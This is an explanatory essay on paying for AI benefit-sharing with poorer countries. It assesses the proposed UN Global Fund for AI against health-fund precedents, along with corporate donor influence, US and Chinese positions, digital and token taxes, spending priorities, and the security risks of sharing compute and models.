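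In New Delhi, Guterres said that $3 billion was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of any company with revenue above $300 billion, which in the 2025 financial year included Amazon, Apple and Alphabet but not Microsoft, at about $280 billion. It isn't true of the specialist AI developers, since $3 billion is about 3% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue. The sum is also more than six times what Alphabet would owe in a year under the windfall clause at its 2025 profits. Guterres is right that a few companies could easily afford the fund, but none of them has to pay, and each can wait for the others.

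### Do the health precedents fit?

Guterres supports his options with three examples from global health. All three raised large sums, but each relied mainly on governments.

**Unitaid's airline ticket charge.** Unitaid is an international agency that funds treatments and tests for diseases such as HIV and malaria. France and several other countries add a small charge to airline tickets and give Unitaid some of the proceeds. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, which shows that a tiny payment on a very common transaction can add up and that people will tolerate it. But the charge is a tax, so passengers can't decline to pay it, and airlines that collect it don't lose customers to rivals on the same route that refuse to. Guterres says his version would rely on donations instead, so it would lack the compulsion that made the ticket charge work. Even with compulsion, the charge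 has raised only about $130 million a year, and would take more than twenty years to raise $3 billion at that rate.

Guterres also mentions universal service funds, which might be a closer model. Many countries use them to extend telephone and internet connections to places that companies find unprofitable. Regulators generally require the companies to contribute to these funds too.

The AI fund takes its name and most of its procedures from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The health fund asks donors for new pledges every few years and gets most of its money from governments. It has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year, so the AI fund's initial target is about what the health fund pays out in one year. The health fund pays by results and lets recipient countries design their own programmes.

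Paying by results is harder in AI than in health. A health fund can count the people receiving treatment and the deaths from malaria, but the managers of an AI fund would be tempted to count whatever is easy to count, such as strategies published or officials trained. The United Nations report cites a German course for policymakers as evidence that training works, since 87% of its graduates are said to have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. But the report also acknowledges that many countries with a strategy have no clear plan for carrying it out. A government could meet such a milestone without anybody using AI more. Payment by results is also hardest on the weakest countries, which have the fewest people to run a project and report on it. Guterres suggests ordinary grants for these countries, which are more predictable, so it would probably be sensible to pay for the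 first stage in advance and tie only later payments to results.

The minimum computing capacity a country needs also changes over time, whereas the kind of mosquito net it needed was roughly the same in 2010 as in 2005. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI itself warns that computing equipment can become outdated quickly, so a country that reached the minimum in 2027 might fall below it again by 2030. The plan to close the fund after a few years therefore looks optimistic.

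**Vaccine bonds.** Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, gets some of its money through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, which manages the facility's finances, sells investors bonds backed by these pledges. Gavi can spend the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

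Bonds let a fund spend promised money sooner, but they don't increase the total. Suppose governments promised an AI fund $200 million a year for 15 years, a total of $3 billion. At 5% interest, the fund could raise about $2.1 billion immediately, and the other $900 million would go to investors as interest. For vaccines this can be well worth the interest, because a child vaccinated today may be protected for decades. Guterres thinks AI bonds would suit large investments such as data centres. The building and its power supply would last, but donors would still be paying for the chips long after they became obsolete. Investors also need a binding promise to lend against, so a company's voluntary percentage, which it could withdraw next year, would be worth very little to them.

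Health campaigners could also tell donors how many lives a given sum would save, and donors knew that most of the drugs and vaccines worked. Nobody yet has comparable evidence of how much a dollar spent on AI capacity helps people in a tier 0 country. That alone could explain why governments with shrinking aid budgets have been slow to pledge.

### What would corporate donors get?

A fund that depends on technology companies for money may start to serve their interests. The fund would buy computing, models and training, which its most likely corporate donors sell. Drug companies have a similar interest in health funds, but a country can change its supplier of malaria pills fairly easily. A ministry that has trained its staff and stored its data on one company's cloud service will find it much harder to switch.

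Gifts in kind make this worse. Under one scheme in the 2025 proposal, companies would provide services at a discount or without profit and gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools" in return, which, as described, is an investment. A cloud provider could offer $10 million of computing credits, which cost it far less than that to supply, and be praised for its generosity while signing up a country's first AI developers. The recipients might still be better off than with nothing, particularly since they would get such help only if they asked for it. But $10 million in credits is worth less to them than $10 million in cash, which they could spend with any supplier.

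Guterres anticipated some of this by proposing an advisory group for smaller donors and civil society, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests", and by having the fund make contributions and decisions public. The independent technical panels should also help. But donors would sit on the steering committee, and the proposal does not require companies to withdraw from decisions about products they sell or limit the share of the budget one donor may supply. Both rules would be easy to add. The fund could also accept only cash, buy through open tenders and require that countries be able to move their data and software to another provider.

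Stricter rules would make the fund more trustworthy but less attractive to companies, which have other ways to give. Anthropic, for example, can choose the causes for its own Public Benefit Fund without a UN committee. A donor that supplied a third of the UN fund's budget could also get its way, even without a vote, by hinting that it might not give again. Governments could remove most of that leverage by making the contribution compulsory, because a company can't threaten to withhold money it owes by law.

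## Would governments agree, and would the money help poorer countries?

Nearly all frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so those two governments could do the most to make contributions to the fund compulsory. American politicians and AI companies are already discussing very large AI taxes or government stakes in the industry, but their plans would keep the money in the United States.

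### National plans

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic has suggested national sovereign wealth funds, which are publicly owned investment funds, that would hold stakes in AI. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders cited both ideas in support of a much more drastic bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. According to his summary, any company with AI sales of at least $200 million a year would hand over half its shares in a one-time tax. He values the fund at $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, about $350 billion, which could provide just over $1,000 for everyone in America.

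Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers ordinary taxes. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he wants governments to fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). His advice is for governments in general, but Malawi has no frontier developer to tax.

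A politician who wanted to send some of this money abroad would have to ask voters to accept less. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries gave more than that in 2023. Even if Congress taxed AI heavily, the proceeds would go into the general budget unless the law reserved them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about any group an AI tax is meant to help, and cites California's tobacco tax, part of which the state must spend on public programmes such as smoking prevention in schools. Foreign recipients would especially need such a rule because they can't vote in US elections.

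The best reply is that Sanders's own justification for the tax also applies outside the United States. His summary says that AI companies built their models on "our collective human output", and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman on the "learnings of humanity". Kenyans and Indonesians wrote some of that material too. A foreign share could also be small enough to be politically acceptable. One percent of the $350 billion dividend would be $3.5 billion a year, which is more than the $3 billion target for the UN's Global Fund for AI and would cost each American about $10.

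The dividend is far from certain. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* reports that the bill bars the fund from selling its shares and doesn't explain where the annual 5% would come from. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none. Axios also reports that the White House has been considering smaller equity stakes, so some form of public ownership has support in both camps. Neither camp has proposed sharing the returns with other countries.

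### The American position at the UN

The United States has opposed UN bodies on AI that have far less power than a fund would. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel whose job is to write an annual report. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". On 23 September the Security Council met to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, told it that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

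A levy on American companies, set and collected by an international body, therefore has no chance under this administration. A fund that only made grants could be acceptable in principle, because it would make no rules. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working with other countries on narrower problems, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports. Washington could collect the money under its own law and decide each year whether to pay it into the fund. That would fit the stated American position, but recipients could not rely on the payments.

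The United States might also agree out of self-interest. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that it could share benefits to secure its own lead in AI and to bring other states into safety agreements. But the administration prefers to win influence by selling American technology. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a strategy of setting global standards in practice by spreading American chips, models and software. A government with that aim would rather subsidise purchases of American AI than hand out cash. The existing subsidies are tiny. Dennis and colleagues found that the US export bank authorised less than $8 million of financing for AI purchases by poorer countries between January 2020 and September 2023.

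China is friendlier to the UN. It doesn't oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and its representative asked the new scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Neither position commits China to paying for anything. Other governments could start a fund without either power, as France and its partners did with the airline ticket charge. They could raise money from frontier developers based abroad by taxing what those companies sell to their own citizens.

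### Could poorer countries collect the money themselves?

In a country behind the technological frontier, part of the income from AI may go to foreign owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that this could reduce measured inequality within the country, but only by making it poorer overall. An obvious remedy is to tax that income before it leaves the country.

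Most tax treaties make it hard for countries to tax foreign AI companies. They generally let a government tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence in the country, a rule that dates from the 1920s. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. An AI company can also sell subscriptions in a country without having an office there.

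Kenya has tried to avoid this problem by taxing foreign companies' digital sales instead of their profits. It has no tax treaty with the United States, so it has more freedom than many countries to do this. In 2021 it introduced a 1.5% tax on foreign digital services such as streaming and ride-hailing apps. That tax brought in only $5 million in 2024, and in December 2024 Kenya replaced it with a levy with an effective rate of 3%. Together the two taxes raised $12 million, or about 20 cents per Kenyan, in the latest fiscal year that Human Rights Watch reports.

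This is a trivial amount for a country of more than 50 million people, but it is more than the about $8 million a year that each vulnerable country would get if the UN's fund were split equally. However, Kenya's economy is larger than those of most vulnerable countries, and its tax covers far more than AI.

American pressure limits how far such taxes can go. It has led other countries to withdraw similar ones, and Kenya faces it too. Human Rights Watch puts more hope in a UN tax convention that dozens of governments are negotiating and could adopt in 2027. African countries want the convention to let governments tax services where customers pay for or use them, which could cover digital subscriptions.

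The United States has withdrawn from the talks, and the convention can't bind it unless it joins. A government that already has a tax treaty with the United States would still have to honour it, renegotiate it or leave it. The convention could still be useful without American membership. The sales take place in the countries that would join, and Washington would find it harder to punish dozens of governments for the same tax than to punish Kenya alone.

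Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a surcharge of, say, 10% on what customers pay to use an AI model. The money would go to the government of the country where the customer is. The cloud company that runs the model would check how many tokens the developer had billed, since the developer has a reason to under-report. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so as not to discourage businesses from building on AI. Rates would vary by language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that AI superpowers might veto the tax. Poorer countries would also depend on cloud companies, most of them foreign, for an honest count of tokens.

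A right to tax AI subscriptions raises the most money in the countries that spend the most on them. Suppose a million people in one country each pay $20 a month for a subscription. A 3% tax raises $7.2 million a year. In a country with 10,000 subscribers, the same tax raises $72,000, however poor the rest of the population is. If the company adds 3% to its price, the local subscribers pay the tax and no new money arrives from abroad. A fund can send the most to the countries with the fewest customers, and all of that money is new to them.

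Tax revenue belongs to the government that collects it, and no donor can attach conditions to it. Taxing rights would probably be better than a fund for countries with big markets, such as India, but not for countries with small ones, such as Chad.

### What should the money buy?

The evidence is strongest for giving people cash. Economists have tested cash transfers in many randomised trials in poor countries, and recipients typically eat better and own more, with little sign that they work less. People can also spend cash on AI if that is what they need most. But cash payments to households don't build power lines or sewers. Katya Klinova, who leads humanitarian and development AI work at UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab, mentions villages where people own smartphones but live in houses with dirt floors and no sanitation. A fund could pay governments to build what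 is missing, but politicians might divert the money. If the fund bypasses governments, outsiders decide how to distribute wealth inside someone else's country, which becomes harder to defend as the sums grow.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology can do more good than money, because aid comes with conditions and distortions. Their main example is the mobile phone, which has helped people in low-income countries earn more, get information and cope with emergencies. But conditions are a fault of official aid, and cash can be given without them. Mobile phones also spread largely because people bought them, and cash would have helped people do that.

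**Access to models** is getting cheaper without a fund, but regular use is still expensive for many people in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through its developer's paid interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, though some customers in rich countries would disguise their location to get the lower price.

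A discount doesn't help anyone who is offline. One study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of city dwellers in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Women in the region were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Free subscriptions would therefore go mainly to people already better off than their neighbours.

**Capacity-building** is supposed to last longer, but the people it trains can leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Skills, data and computing power are also of little use separately, because a computing cluster sits idle without engineers, and engineers go abroad if they have nothing to work with. A programme that pays for these together, including jobs, is more likely to work than a training course, but it costs much more. Dennis and colleagues consider basic digital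 infrastructure a promising and low-risk place to start. That seems right, since a country will want better internet connections even if its AI strategy fails.

**AI built for development needs** is Klinova's own suggestion. She thinks redistribution and cheap access are both necessary but insufficient, because companies have little reason to work on the problems of people who can't pay. Even with an AI system that could discover drugs for any disease, companies might still focus on the diseases of rich countries, as the pharmaceutical industry has. Klinova would fund specific tools that poorer countries help to design and own, and new tests of whether they work, such as measuring how much more service workers produce with an AI system's help.

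Her argument about drugs holds however capable AI becomes, because it concerns what people use the systems for. Her case for developing separate, narrower capabilities weakens as general models improve. She also offers little evidence. She cites DISHA, a UN initiative that brings together technology companies, charities and researchers, as proof that such collaboration is possible, but gives no figures for lives saved or incomes raised.

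A sensible fund would probably give most of its money to very poor people as cash and spend the rest on things that neither households nor companies will buy, such as rural connections and research on neglected diseases. Large computing clusters would be its lowest priority.

### Would sharing make countries more dependent?

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) doubt that "sharing" is the right word, because it can disguise dependence on the giver. They also think the word "benefits" hides that the profits came partly from extracting resources from the countries now expected to be grateful. They expect the United States and China to use benefit-sharing to win allies, as they do with foreign aid. Poorer countries would have to choose a side and would have no more control over AI than before.

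They also think countries have a poor record of sharing benefits with each other. Under several global health agreements, countries that give foreign researchers access to genetic resources are supposed to share in the benefits, but they usually don't receive the resulting products, such as those developed for pandemics. The UN also called for space exploration to benefit everyone, but poorer countries have gained little from space technology.

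A donor can coerce a recipient country by threatening to withdraw its support. Dennis and colleagues describe another form of coercion, in which a powerful state might restrict exports of a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

These objections are strong against gifts of technology, but much weaker against money that the giver can't take back. In the health cases, rich countries kept control of the products and poorer countries had only a promise. A fund that already owned its shares wouldn't have to ask anyone for next year's payment. Klinova also worries that redistribution relies on powerful actors staying willing to share. Permanent ownership is the best protection against the giver changing its mind. Refusing the money wouldn't make a country independent, because it would still use foreign AI and have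 less to spend on alternatives.

Wiaterek and Snoeij would prefer that countries bargain rather than wait for gifts. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market and might demand both access to the best models and help building its own. Small countries such as Malawi lack this leverage, so the strategy would work for them only if they negotiated as a bloc.

### Security

The AI systems most worth sharing would often be the most dangerous. Sharing computing power or advanced models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks, and the victims might well include the poorer countries it was meant to help. It could also bring more competitors into the race to build powerful AI, and Dennis and colleagues warn that competition may push developers to cut back on safety testing. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023)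 saw the same difficulty in their proposal for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership to spread access to the most advanced systems.

Giving money is safer than giving chips because it leaves existing export controls in place. A government that wants to spend its grant on advanced chips still has to find a seller, and the exporting country can block the sale. If a fund delivers the chips itself, they have already passed that check. Renting out computing power through the cloud is between the two in safety, since the provider can look for signs that a customer is training a dangerous model and cut off access.

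A country's share of the UN's fund would be far too small to train a model close to the frontier. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used $78 million of computing power to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and a forecast that the largest training runs could cost $1 billion by 2027. A country could perhaps use its share to reproduce an older model, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, but anyone can already download models that good. A fund that distributed hundreds of billions of dollars would deserve more caution, particularly if governments received the money in large sums.

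Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, try to combine all of these concerns. Their framework, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, has three pillars:

- redistribution of economic gains
- technology transfer and capacity-building
- non-proliferation, which means stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities

The last two can conflict. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), a related set of recommendations for the New Delhi summit, asked governments to commit to models that anyone can download and to shared data in many languages. Nobody can withdraw such a model once people have copied it. The recommendations reduce the danger by favoring small, efficient models for uses such as health and farming, but the most advanced models would still be a problem.

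Safety conditions can also revive the complaint about dependence. Dennis and colleagues compare them to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons while a few kept theirs. That inequality has caused growing resentment. A country that receives AI chips might likewise have to let foreigners monitor how it uses them. Such conditions are reasonable for chips and advanced models, which can themselves be dangerous. Cash for poor households poses no comparable danger, so a fund could pay it without asking their government to sign an agreement.
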